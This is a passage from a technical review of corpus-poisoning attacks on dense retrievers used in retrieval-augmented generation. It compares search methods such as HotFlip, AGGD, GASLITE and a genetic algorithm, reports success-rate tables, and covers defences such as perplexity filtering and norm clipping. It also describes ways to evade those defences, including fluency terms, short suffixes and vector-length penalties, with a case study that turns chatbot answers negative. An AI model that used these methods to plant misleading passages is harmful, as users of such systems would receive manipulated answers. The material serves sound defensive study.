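| Natural Questions, 1 passage | 84.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Natural Questions, 10 passages | 98.1% | 52.5% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Natural Questions, 50 passages | 99.4% | 80.9% | 18.8% | 28.3% | 34.3% |
| MS MARCO, 1 passage | 75.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MS MARCO, 10 passages | 92.2% | 20.9% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| MS MARCO, 50 passages | 98.6% | 34.9% | 13.9% | 16.3% | 11.6% |

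A single planted passage reached the first 20 results for most questions put to Contriever. The other four models, all trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages, were much harder to attack with one passage. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions test set for every model.

Li and colleagues' 2025 reproduction largely matched the results of Zhong and colleagues, with one big exception. A single passage against Contriever-ms succeeded on 48.4% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.5% in the original study. The rate for a single passage depends on one run of a random search, so an unlucky run may explain the original figure.

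Newer retrievers resist this attack better. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran it against Contriever and seven newer models, six of them built on large language models, and averaged the results over five random seeds. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the top-20 rate was 94.8% for Contriever, 21.2% for BGE-M3, 5.2% for Qwen3-Embedding and 0.0% for GTE. The attack was more effective on HotpotQA, where the rate reached 55.0% for BGE-M3 and 43.8% for Linq, which had stayed below 15% on Natural Questions.

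A low rate here means that this search failed, but an effective passage may still exist. The rates also vary between implementations. Ten passages against Contriever on MS MARCO succeeded on 92.2% of queries in 2023, but on an average of 49.0% in the 2026 tests, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between seeds.

### Other collections and other kinds of retriever

Passages written for one collection also worked well in others, at least against Contriever. Zhong and colleagues tested this on no other model. The 50 passages written from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of finance questions in FiQA, 97.2% of queries on Quora, 97.9% of claims in the fact-checking set FEVER and 76.1% of queries in SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers.

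One possible explanation is that the other datasets contain similar questions. To test this, the researchers planted only one of the 50 passages for each test query, the one that scored highest for the most similar training question. If similar questions explained the results, that passage should have done nearly as well as all 50.

| Test queries | All 50 passages | Only the passage for the most similar training question |
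|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| HotpotQA | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Quora | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| FiQA | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| SCIDOCS | 76.1% | 25.2% |
| ArguAna | 69.6% | 23.5% |

The single passage did nearly as well on HotpotQA, whose questions also concern Wikipedia. On SCIDOCS and ArguAna its success rate fell by about two thirds, so most successes there depended on passages written for very different questions. An attacker who guesses the wrong topics can therefore still do a lot of damage against Contriever.

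However, the passages almost never transferred to other retrievers. Li and colleagues found the same in 2026, when they tested every pairing of their eight retrievers on three datasets. No transfer rate reached 1%. They did not test attacks that first train a surrogate, such as MCARA.

Zhong and colleagues also attacked ColBERT, which keeps one vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. For query token vectors $q_i$ and passage token vectors $d_j$, its score is

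$$s(q,p) = \sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

The score uses only each query token's best match in the passage. Replacing a passage token therefore changes the score only if the old token was a query token's best match or the new one becomes one. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 11.5% of Natural Questions queries. The rate was 20.1% with 250 tokens, probably because a longer passage has more chances to match each query token. Length mattered less against Contriever-ms, a single-vector model, where the rate rose from 63.5% with 10 tokens to 81.6% with 20 and then stayed about the same up to 100.

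The attack failed against BM25. When Zhong and colleagues used BM25's score as the objective, the search produced passages that repeated one token, such as "what" 50 times, and none of the 50 passages reached the top 20 for any query. BM25 gives common words little weight, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so a passage of question words ranks below any genuine passage that contains the query's rarer terms. The passages optimized against Contriever also failed against BM25.

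### Carrying a message

The passages described so far carry no message, so they can displace good results but cannot spread a false claim. Zhong and colleagues therefore began each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation and optimised only the tokens after it. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

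The starting text accounts for only a small part of this drop. The passages with a message started from the fixed sentence followed by blank placeholder tokens, instead of from natural text, but starting from placeholders alone lowered the ten-passage rate only to 95.8%. The fixed sentence probably caused most of the drop, because its topic moves the passage's vector away from the queries.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that users would see the message after two or three queries. This assumes that users read all 20 results, because an adversarial passage in 20th place counts as a success.

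The attack is also less effective when the attacker has to submit text, because the retriever may split it into tokens other than the optimised ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif give an example from BERT's tokenizer: the pieces "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" join into a string that the tokenizer splits into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia".

When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the 2023 method with a fixed message and inserted the result as text, its results were much worse than the original figures. For single known queries put to Contriever, the method brought the message into the top ten 49% of the time, while appending the query to the message worked 96% of the time. They attribute the poor results mainly to the changed tokens. They also stopped the search after about 67 minutes per passage, compared with the original four hours, so a longer run might have done better.

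### Why the text is gibberish

One of the passages targets a group of basketball questions, such as how many points LeBron James scored in the finals. It includes the words "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk". Some of these fit the topic, because the Bulls are a Chicago team and Bill Russell was a famous player. Other passages have almost no visible connection to their queries. One that Zhong and colleagues wrote for questions about songs and guitarists mentions a vampire, a hurricane and the FBI, but hardly anything about music.

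The objective has no term for fluency and scores a passage only by how close its vector is to those of the queries. A jumble of fragments therefore scores higher than a clear sentence if its vector is slightly closer. Song and colleagues, by contrast, had used a language model to propose the words of their natural collisions.

The search also changes one position at a time, while getting from one sensible sentence to another usually means changing several words together. To turn "the team won the final" into "the player scored ten points", for example, a search that replaces single words has to pass through phrases such as "the player won ten final". An attacker who wanted fluent text would need a way to get past these broken phrases, but nothing in Zhong and colleagues' search makes it avoid or repair them. It selects each new token by its effect on similarity given the other 49, and after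 about 100 visits to each position, little may be left of the natural passage it started from.

Many of the candidate tokens are not whole words, because BERT's vocabulary includes pieces that normally occur only inside longer ones. The gradient shortlist ranks these pieces with all other tokens by the direction and length of their embeddings, so a piece from the middle of a chemical name can be placed after "the" if its embedding points in the right direction. Retrievers built on multilingual language models have larger vocabularies, and the passages generated against them look even stranger. Those that Li and colleagues generated in 2026 against DIVER, one of their language-model retrievers, mix English fragments with Chinese, Turkish and German ones.

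A rough count shows that such a search is very unlikely to produce fluent text by accident. With the vocabulary of 32,500 tokens that Su and colleagues used in their estimate, there are about $10^{225}$ possible texts of 50 tokens. Perplexity can be used to estimate how many of these are fluent. A perplexity of 220 means that the language model is as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 220 equally likely options. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, found that 99% of MS MARCO documents have a perplexity below 220. Even with that generous limit, only about $220^{50}$, or $10^{117}$, of the possible texts are reasonably fluent, which is roughly one in $10^{108}$.

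An encoder maps all these texts to vectors of a few hundred numbers, so a huge number of the vectors must lie very close together. Consistent with this, searches that start from natural text and from placeholders pass through different texts but succeed almost equally often. With 50 passages against Contriever on Natural Questions, the 2026 results also varied by only about one percentage point between seeds. $10^{117}$ is still an enormous number, so some fluent texts may have nearly the same vector as the gibberish, but an attacker whose search is guided only by similarity has no way to look for them.

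### Why long vectors help

When a retriever scores by inner product, the attacker has another reason to abandon natural text, because a longer vector can make up for a poor angle to the query. Poor angles are hard to avoid when one passage targets many different queries, since its vector cannot point toward all of them at once. If $n$ query vectors were all at right angles to one another, the highest cosine a passage could have with all of them equally would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 25 queries. Real queries are less spread out, but a similar limit applies.

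Li and colleagues measured a vector length of 8.51 for adversarial passages and 1.69 for genuine ones. With a query vector of length 1, an adversarial passage with a cosine of only 0.2 scores 8.51 × 0.2 = 1.70. A genuine passage scores at most 1.69, when it points in exactly the query's direction. This difference in length helps explain how one passage could reach the top 20 for 84.2% of questions on all sorts of topics.

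Genuine passages have vectors of similar length, so the search has to go beyond ordinary text to find much longer vectors. The contrastive loss does not keep the vectors of jumbled fragments short.

Results on Contriever with cosine similarity, which compares vectors by direction alone, also suggest that vector length matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov used HotFlip to write 500 documents for this setup. The documents reached the top 20 for about 1% of MS MARCO queries, compared with 98.6% for Zhong and colleagues' 50 passages. The comparison is imperfect because the 500 documents had at most 32 tokens each and the search considered only ten replacements at each step. Long vectors do not fully explain the gibberish, since Ben-Tov and Sharif's optimised text against E5, which also uses cosine similarity, is just as unreadable.

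### Filtering by likelihood

Zhong and colleagues tested a simple way to detect the passages by their unnatural text, using the average token log-probability under GPT-2, which is the negative log of perplexity. This score almost perfectly separated ten adversarial passages written to attack Contriever from Wikipedia passages.

Ten passages are a small sample, but later measurements support the same conclusion. The lowest perplexity Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov measured among their HotFlip documents was 1,308, about six times the limit of 220 that 99% of MS MARCO passages fall within. A filter with its threshold between these two values would have caught every HotFlip document and removed at most 1% of the genuine passages. A threshold of 220 would still remove about 88,000 passages from MS MARCO, so a defender would do better to set it near 1,300.

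A passage with a readable message would be harder to catch. Suppose half of its tokens form a message with a perplexity of 50 and the other half are gibberish with a perplexity of 1,308. If the halves do not affect each other's scores, the perplexity of the whole passage is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{50 \times 1308} \approx 256$, which is just above 220 and far below the threshold of 1,300. Most gibberish scores higher than 1,308, which would raise the overall perplexity, and a defender could also avoid the problem by scoring short stretches of text separately.

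Zhong and colleagues expected attackers to get past the likelihood filter by making their search favor natural language. Their own search did not do this, so the filter's near-perfect separation applies only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

### Clipping long vectors

The other defence they tested, norm clipping, limits the length of passage vectors. It needs no language model and does not remove any passages. The search system chooses a maximum length $\alpha$ and shortens every longer vector to it without changing its direction:

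$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E_P(p)\cdot\frac{\min(\lVert E_P(p)\rVert,\ \alpha)}{\lVert E_P(p)\rVert}$$

For a vector shorter than $\alpha$, the fraction is 1, so the vector stays the same. (The published paper has the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors longer.) With $\alpha = 1.75$, the score of the adversarial passage in the example above, which has length 8.51 and cosine 0.2, drops from 1.70 to 0.35, while a genuine passage of length 1.69 keeps its score.

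Zhong and colleagues tested several limits with Contriever and 50 passages on Natural Questions. Retrieval accuracy here means top-20 accuracy on a collection without adversarial passages.

| Maximum length $\alpha$ | Attack success rate | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
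| Close to 0 (same ranking as cosine similarity) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping at 1.75 nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. This loss affects ordinary users even when no one has attacked the collection. Looser limits did not reduce it. Accuracy was slightly lower at 2.25 than at 1.75, even though the looser limit changes fewer vectors, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain why.

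The attack success rates probably overstate how well clipping works as a defence. Zhong and colleagues optimised the passages with no limit on vector length, then clipped the vectors without rerunning the search against the clipped scores. An attacker who knew about the limit could focus on reducing the angle between the passage and query vectors instead. They also warn that vector length may be a weaker signal when the attacker targets a narrow set of queries, because a passage vector can point close to all of them and doesn't need to be as long.

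Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested an adaptive attack on a related defence, which removes any passage whose vector is longer than the longest genuine one. They attacked Contriever-ms with ten passages per concept, and the filter caught their ordinary adversarial passages. They then added a penalty on vector length to the objective and reran the search. The new passages had much shorter vectors and reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after filtering, compared with about 0% for earlier methods. The penalty made the passages less effective, so the filter still limited the damage. Clipping may be easier to get around than this figure suggests, because it leaves every passage in the collection, and an attacker who finds a good enough direction no longer needs the extra length. Later attacks found such directions against retrievers that use cosine similarity.

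## Stronger gradient search and the differences between retrievers, 2024 to 2026

When an attack on a retriever fails, the retriever may be robust, or the search may have missed a passage that would have worked. The 2023 experiments left unclear which was true, because they used one fairly basic search on a handful of models. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers improved the search and ran it on many more retrievers.

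### AGGD: searching every position at once

Su and colleagues started from an inefficiency in HotFlip, which tests replacements at one random position per step. If none of them helps, the next step may draw the same position and repeat the same tests. In a two-token text, the chance of drawing the same position again is one half. The shortlist for each position also includes many poor candidates. The gradient usually ranks the best token near the top, so running the encoder to test the token ranked 120th is seldom useful.

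Approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD) runs as many tests per step as HotFlip but spreads them over the whole passage. With 30 tokens and 150 tests per step, HotFlip tries the 150 most promising tokens at one position, while AGGD tries the top five at each of the 30 positions. AGGD computes the true score of all 150 altered passages and keeps the best one if it beats the current text. If none does, it tries the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, and continues down the ranking until a swap improves the score. It then recomputes the gradient and starts again from the top five.

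Su and colleagues compared the candidate shortlists from AGGD and HotFlip on 400 random starting points against Contriever. AGGD's list contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%. They then planted a single passage and measured the top-20 attack success rate, averaged over four runs.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, HotFlip | Natural Questions, AGGD | MS MARCO, HotFlip | MS MARCO, AGGD |
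|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1% | 92.5% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Contriever-ms | 58.4% | 63.5% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 65.7% | 80.9% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| DPR, several datasets | 5.4% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 2.0% | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

(The paper's introduction gives 65.68% as AGGD's rate against ANCE on MS MARCO. In the results, that is HotFlip's rate on Natural Questions.)

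Only ANCE shows a clear gain. Most of the other differences are smaller than the spread between runs, which reached 17 percentage points for AGGD against Contriever-ms on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO rates are all multiples of 1/172, which would fit four runs on 43 test queries each. If so, a single query changes a run's rate by more than two percentage points.

The rates are high partly because the test collections were small. Su and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages from each collection, so a planted passage had fewer others to outrank. In the 2023 experiments, one HotFlip passage against ANCE reached the top 20 for 1.0% of questions on the full Natural Questions collection, compared with 65.7% in Su and colleagues' tests.

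AGGD's advantage over HotFlip did not always carry over to other collections. AGGD's passages written from Natural Questions did worse than HotFlip's on four of five other collections against Contriever, but better on all five against ANCE. AGGD's output is still gibberish, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could easily detect and filter it.

### One target vector in place of thousands of queries

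Ben-Tov and Sharif went back to the objective itself. The attacker wants a passage $a$ to appear in the first $k$ results for as many queries as possible. For a query $q$, this happens when the passage outscores the one currently in $k$th place. If $\epsilon_q$ is the score of that $k$th passage, the attacker wants to maximise

$$\Pr_q\left[s(q,a) > \epsilon_q\right] \approx \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[s(q,a) > \epsilon_q\right]$$

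The right-hand side uses the attacker's sample of queries $Q$ to stand for all future ones, and the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An attacker cannot optimise this directly. Computing $\epsilon_q$ requires access to the collection, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction. Replacing each 0 or 1 with the score itself removes both problems, and because the inner product is linear, the sum collapses into a single term:

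$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(a) = \bar{q}\cdot E_P(a), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_Q(q)$$

This is the 2023 objective in a form that takes less computation. The attacker computes the mean query vector (the centroid, $\bar{q}$) once and then compares each candidate passage with it, however many queries it represents. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the score from this comparison and the success rate on unseen queries rose together during the search.

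Li and colleagues used the same identity in their 2025 reproduction of the HotFlip attack. The original code computed a gradient for every query-passage pair in a batch. They replaced each batch with its mean vector, which cut the time per passage to 15 minutes. The two calculations are equivalent for retrievers that use the inner product, so the change should not weaken the attack. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the fast version reached the top 20 for 43.4% of queries to ANCE, compared with 34.5% for the original code, and for 99.4% of queries to Contriever, compared with 99.2%. Results with a single passage were less reliable. Against Contriever, the fast version's standard deviation between random seeds was 19.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the original code.

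### How GASLITE chooses tokens

Ben-Tov and Sharif named their attack GASLITE. It keeps a fixed message at the start of the passage and optimises a suffix of up to 100 tokens after it. Like its predecessors, it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then computes their true scores, but it differs from HotFlip in three ways:

- **Averaged gradients.** GASLITE makes 50 copies of the suffix, changes one random token in each, and averages the gradients of all the copies. The average is less tied to the exact wording of the moment.
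- **Several replacements per gradient.** GASLITE picks 20 positions at random and works through them one at a time. At each one it tests the shortlisted tokens, keeps the best and carries the improved text on to the next position. One round of gradient computation therefore pays for up to 20 swaps.
- **A check that the text survives.** For each candidate, GASLITE converts the tokens to text and splits that text into tokens again. It discards any candidate that comes back as a different sequence.

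Ben-Tov and Sharif removed parts of their method one at a time to measure what each contributes. They wrote one passage against E5 for queries about Harry Potter and tested it on those same queries. With the full method, the passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of them. Success fell to 80.7% with one replacement per gradient, 74.4% without the text check and 71.2% without averaging. When they also went back to summing over individual queries instead of using the centroid, success fell to 7.2%. That last figure mostly reflects speed, since the sum is much slower to compute and their code is tuned for the centroid.

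### Nine retrievers and three kinds of target

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine retrievers on the full MS MARCO collection. Eight of them have about 110 million parameters, and the ninth, MiniLM, has 23 million. For the concept tests, they chose eight subjects, including vaccines, mortgages, golf and Boston. They used half of the queries on each subject to write the attack passages and the other half to test them. For the broadest test, they used 25,000 queries on all subjects to write 100 passages, and tested them on about 7,000 other queries.

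The table gives top-10 success rates. In the last column, vectors placed exactly at the centroids of the query clusters replace the 100 passages. Attackers can't submit vectors, so this column shows roughly what the attack would achieve if the search for text were perfect.

| Retriever | Similarity | One known query, 1 passage | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages | Any query, 100 ideal vectors |
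|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Inner product | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-ms | Inner product | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| ANCE | Inner product | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| MPNet, inner-product version | Inner product | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
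| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE's passage ranked first every time, on every retriever in the table. Depending on the retriever, appending the query to the message put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, and the 2023 method did so for 27% to 100%.

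The concept results depend much more on the quality of the search. With ten passages per concept, the 2023 method reached 16% of queries on average, while GASLITE reached more than 60% in slightly less computing time. Filling the suffix with sample queries reached 1%. GASLITE also worked on test queries less similar to the attacker's. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least like any the attacker had used, the rate fell from 72% to 59% for mortgages and from 64% to 57% for the iPhone.

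For attacks on any query, the last column separates the two explanations for failure. Against MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, even ideal vectors reach only about 1% of queries, so a better search for text would hardly help. Against E5 and Arctic, ideal vectors reach four to five times as many queries as GASLITE's text. Those retrievers look moderately safe because nobody has found the right text, and a stronger search could reach more queries. Natural Questions was an easier target than MS MARCO. The same attack with 100 passages reached 45.4% of Natural Questions queries against E5 and 41.3% against ANCE.

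Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their passages in less controlled conditions in two case studies. In the first, they took ten passages disparaging Harry Potter that they had already written to attack MiniLM, and inserted them unchanged into the text of the novels in an open-source chat application. The application cut the books into chunks, sometimes merging an adversarial passage with ordinary text. A planted passage was still among the three chunks given to the language model for 13 of 20 questions, and seven of the 20 answers turned negative about the character. In the second study, they attacked E5 to promote an invented phone brand, and also added 200 passages advertising real competitors. Ten plain copies of the invented brand's advertisement never reached the top ten results, but with optimised suffixes the brand appeared there for 76.2% of unseen queries about phones.

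### What a fluency term costs

GASLITE's ordinary suffixes are unreadable, and a perplexity filter caught them. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore added a fluency term to the objective:

$$\bar{q}\cdot E_P(a) - \alpha\,\log \mathrm{PPL}(a)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much similarity the attacker will give up for lower perplexity. The researchers also allowed only replacement tokens that GPT-2 ranked in its top 1% for that position. The fluency and similarity gradients have to refer to the same tokens, but GPT-2 splits text differently from BERT, so the researchers trained a GPT-2 model from scratch with BERT's vocabulary.

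Raising $\alpha$ reduced similarity only moderately. They chose a weight that kept the passages' perplexity near the average for genuine ones, and against E5 the attack kept most of its success after filtering. This loss is much smaller than Song and colleagues found for fluent collisions in document retrieval, though the two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the type of ranking model.

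The test makes the fluent version look better than it is, because the filter used a lenient threshold that allowed no false positives, and because the passages made little sense despite their low perplexity. One suffix about Harry Potter is grammatical for a few words at a time, but moves from a fire lizard to a tree and then says that Potter has not been in any books. A person would notice this, and a language model asked whether the passage makes sense might too.

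A simpler method, shortening the suffix to ten tokens, also got past the filter because the fluent message then counts for more of the average. For example, if a 25-token message has a perplexity of 50 and the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole passage has a perplexity of roughly 190 with a ten-token suffix and 2,000 with a 100-token suffix.

Filtering by vector length, the other defence they tested, hurt the attack much more than filtering by perplexity.

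### Attacking without queries or without the model

All these attacks need sample queries, which a search company would normally keep private. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues tested HotFlip without sample queries on ArguAna and FiQA. They clustered the documents in each collection instead and wrote each adversarial passage to match the centre of a cluster. Against Contriever and Contriever-ms, planting adversarial passages equal to 0.01% of the collection (about one in ArguAna and six in FiQA) was enough to reach the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The attack had almost no effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a stronger retriever of similar size.

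Documents are easier to obtain than queries, but this version assumes the attacker can read the collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif avoided this assumption by having a language model generate about 250 queries on each concept. Passages written from these queries sometimes did about as well as passages written from real ones, but the results depended heavily on how varied the generated queries were.

Attacking a model without its weights was harder. Li and colleagues' reproduction tested seven retrievers and confirmed that HotFlip's passages almost never work on another model. GASLITE's passages also transferred poorly in general, but they did work between related models: between the two Contrievers, between the two versions of MPNet, and between E5 and Arctic, whose developers started from E5. An attacker who knows only a model's family may therefore have some chance of success, which experiments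 with the weaker 2023 attack had not shown.

### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest three possible causes for the differences in their results: the similarity measure, how a model spreads texts through its embedding space, and the variety of the targeted queries. They present these as correlations and leave causation to later work.

They argue against the inner product because an attacker can increase a vector's length to compensate for a poor angle to the query. With ten passages per concept, the four inner-product retrievers in the table average 79%, compared with 52% for the five that use cosine similarity. Most of that gap comes from the two Contrievers. Without them, the inner-product average is 58%, and two of the cosine retrievers, Arctic and E5, are easier to attack than either remaining inner-product model. The two versions of MPNet are a closer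 comparison because they share a pretrained base model. The inner-product version was about twice as vulnerable, at 55.6% against 26.5%, although they also differ in how they combine token vectors into one embedding.

An attacker can exploit the inner product only if they can find text with an unusually long vector, and models differ greatly in how long these vectors get. In Li and colleagues' query-free tests, adversarial passages had vectors about five times as long as genuine ones in Contriever, but only 8% longer in Dragon+ (70.87 compared with 65.65). It is not yet known why the search can inflate the vector in some encoders and not in others.

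Length cannot explain the differences among cosine retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute them to anisotropy, the crowding of a model's embeddings into a narrow cone. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. In E5, however, queries and unrelated statements had an average cosine of 0.685, compared with 0.016 in MiniLM and 0.001 in the cosine version of MPNet, the two most resistant models.

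A short calculation shows why crowding might help an attacker. Take $n$ query vectors of length 1 whose average cosine with one another is $\rho$. A passage pointing at their centroid has an average cosine with them of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

For 25 queries, this is 0.2 when $\rho = 0$ and 0.72 when $\rho = 0.5$, so one passage can be close to every query at once in a crowded space. But genuine passages also score higher there, and the attacker's passage has to outscore them, so a high average does not guarantee success. Arctic fits the pattern less well, because it was the most vulnerable of the five cosine retrievers even though unrelated statements had a cosine of only 0.166 with the queries in its embedding space.

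Li and colleagues tested the idea on newer models in 2026. Across seven retrievers that use cosine similarity, the average cosine between random documents correlated strongly with attack success on MS MARCO ($r = 0.91$), but they report no such link on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, and seven models are very few for a correlation. They then trained a small Qwen3 model with a penalty for crowded embeddings, which lowered the average cosine between documents on FiQA from 0.801 to 0.139 without reducing retrieval quality. The new model was no more stable when they misspelled or reworded the queries. They report no poisoning attack on it, so whether spreading out the embeddings protects a retriever against planted passages remains untested.

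The table's columns show that narrower ranges of queries are easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suspect that a retriever is weaker on kinds of queries missing from its training data. Contriever is the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO. Its ranking quality on that collection is 20.6 out of 100, while the others score between 36.5 and 41.8. Genuine passages are therefore easier to outrank on Contriever, and even a suffix filled with sample queries had some success.

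Attacks on retrievers are usually tested on Contriever, which is much easier to attack than retrievers outside its family. A single GASLITE passage was retrieved for 99.9% of concept queries on Contriever, compared with 51.4% on Arctic, the most vulnerable retriever outside the Contriever family. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that results on Contriever alone do not represent other models, and recommend testing attacks on retrievers with different similarity measures and embedding spaces.

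### Retrievers built on large language models

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues covers the class of models that now leads retrieval rankings. They ran the faster version of HotFlip against each retriever, using full access to its weights. The table gives top-20 success rates with 50 planted passages, averaged over five seeds. DIVER, ReasonEmbed and ReasonIR are retrievers trained for queries that need reasoning.

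| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
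| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first model, labeled Contriever in the study, is actually Contriever-ms. This helps explain why ten adversarial passages were much less effective on MS MARCO in 2026 than in the 2023 test of the original Contriever. The 2026 rate of 49.0% is fairly close to the 60.9% that the 2025 reproduction found for Contriever-ms.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger retrievers were generally harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of queries against the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model. The trend was similar on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

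Across model families, size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability. Linq is nearly twice as large as DIVER but was three times as vulnerable on HotpotQA. On the same collection, the attack succeeded more than twice as often against ReasonEmbed as against the largest Qwen3 retriever, which has the same size and base model. ReasonEmbed also ranks HotpotQA's genuine passages much less well than Qwen3 does, which may leave more room for planted ones. But Linq ranks them about as well as Qwen3 and was still the easiest of the large models to attack there. MiniLM, the smallest of the nine retrievers Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, was one of the hardest to attack.

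GTE's zeros are the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Unlike most retrievers built on language models, GTE lets each token draw on the tokens both before and after it. Li and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model the same ability and found no consistent gain in robustness. GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to determine what caused the zeros. A rate of exactly zero may also mean that the gradient is a poor guide for this search.

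The multilingual gibberish that the search produced against models such as DIVER is also easy to spot. In an English collection, a defender could flag it by its mixture of scripts, without measuring perplexity.

The low rates in the table come from a weak attack on broad sets of queries. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE against the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack's passages reached the top ten for every known query and, with ten passages per concept, for 43.0% of unseen concept queries. Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter retriever built on an earlier Qwen model, was more resistant at 20.3%, though Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that tuning the attack for larger models would raise that figure. They tested nothing larger, and Li and colleagues did not use GASLITE, so it is still unknown how well retrievers with 7 or 8 billion parameters withstand a strong gradient search.

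## Token attacks that use no gradients, 2024 to 2026

Gradient search needs the retriever's weights, which companies that sell embedding models usually keep secret. But these companies return the embedding of any text a customer sends, which is enough to compute a similarity score. An attacker can change a text and keep the change if the score rises. Researchers have tested how much less effective this method is than gradient search.

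### Random substitution

Su and colleagues used the simplest gradient-free search as a baseline for AGGD. At each step, it draws 150 tokens at random from the vocabulary, tries each in the passage, and keeps the best one if it raises the similarity. HotFlip also tries 150 tokens but uses the gradient to choose them.

One passage built by random substitution and planted among 10,000 reached the top 20 for 80.2% of Natural Questions queries on Contriever, compared with 91.1% for one built by HotFlip. The gap was much wider on ANCE (31.0% against 65.7%) and on Contriever-ms (32.5% against 58.4%). Neither method exceeded 5.4% on the two DPR models.

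A rough calculation suggests why trial and error can do so well on a weak retriever. If 1% of the vocabulary would improve a passage, 150 random draws have a 78% chance of including at least one helpful token. If only 0.1% would, the chance falls to 14%, so the gradient matters more when good replacements are rare. In one comparison on Natural Questions, random substitution had to try 900 tokens per step to match HotFlip, which tried 30, and this made random substitution about 30 times slower.

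### DIGA, a genetic algorithm

*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIGA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate passages and breeds new ones from the best. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho and colleagues, 2024) had already used a genetic algorithm to attack RAG. That attack makes small, typo-like changes to a document and targets one query at a time, while DIGA writes each passage for a whole cluster of queries.

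DIGA relies on two properties of dense retrievers. First, word order has little effect on their similarity scores. Wang and colleagues found that even reversing a sentence barely changed its score. Second, a few words account for most of the score. Deleting "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowers the similarity far more than deleting "is" or "the".

An attacker can therefore concentrate on which words to include and ignore how they fit together. DIGA estimates each token's influence with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are common in one document but rare in the collection. Computing it takes a sample of text but no calls to the retriever. The search then works as follows:

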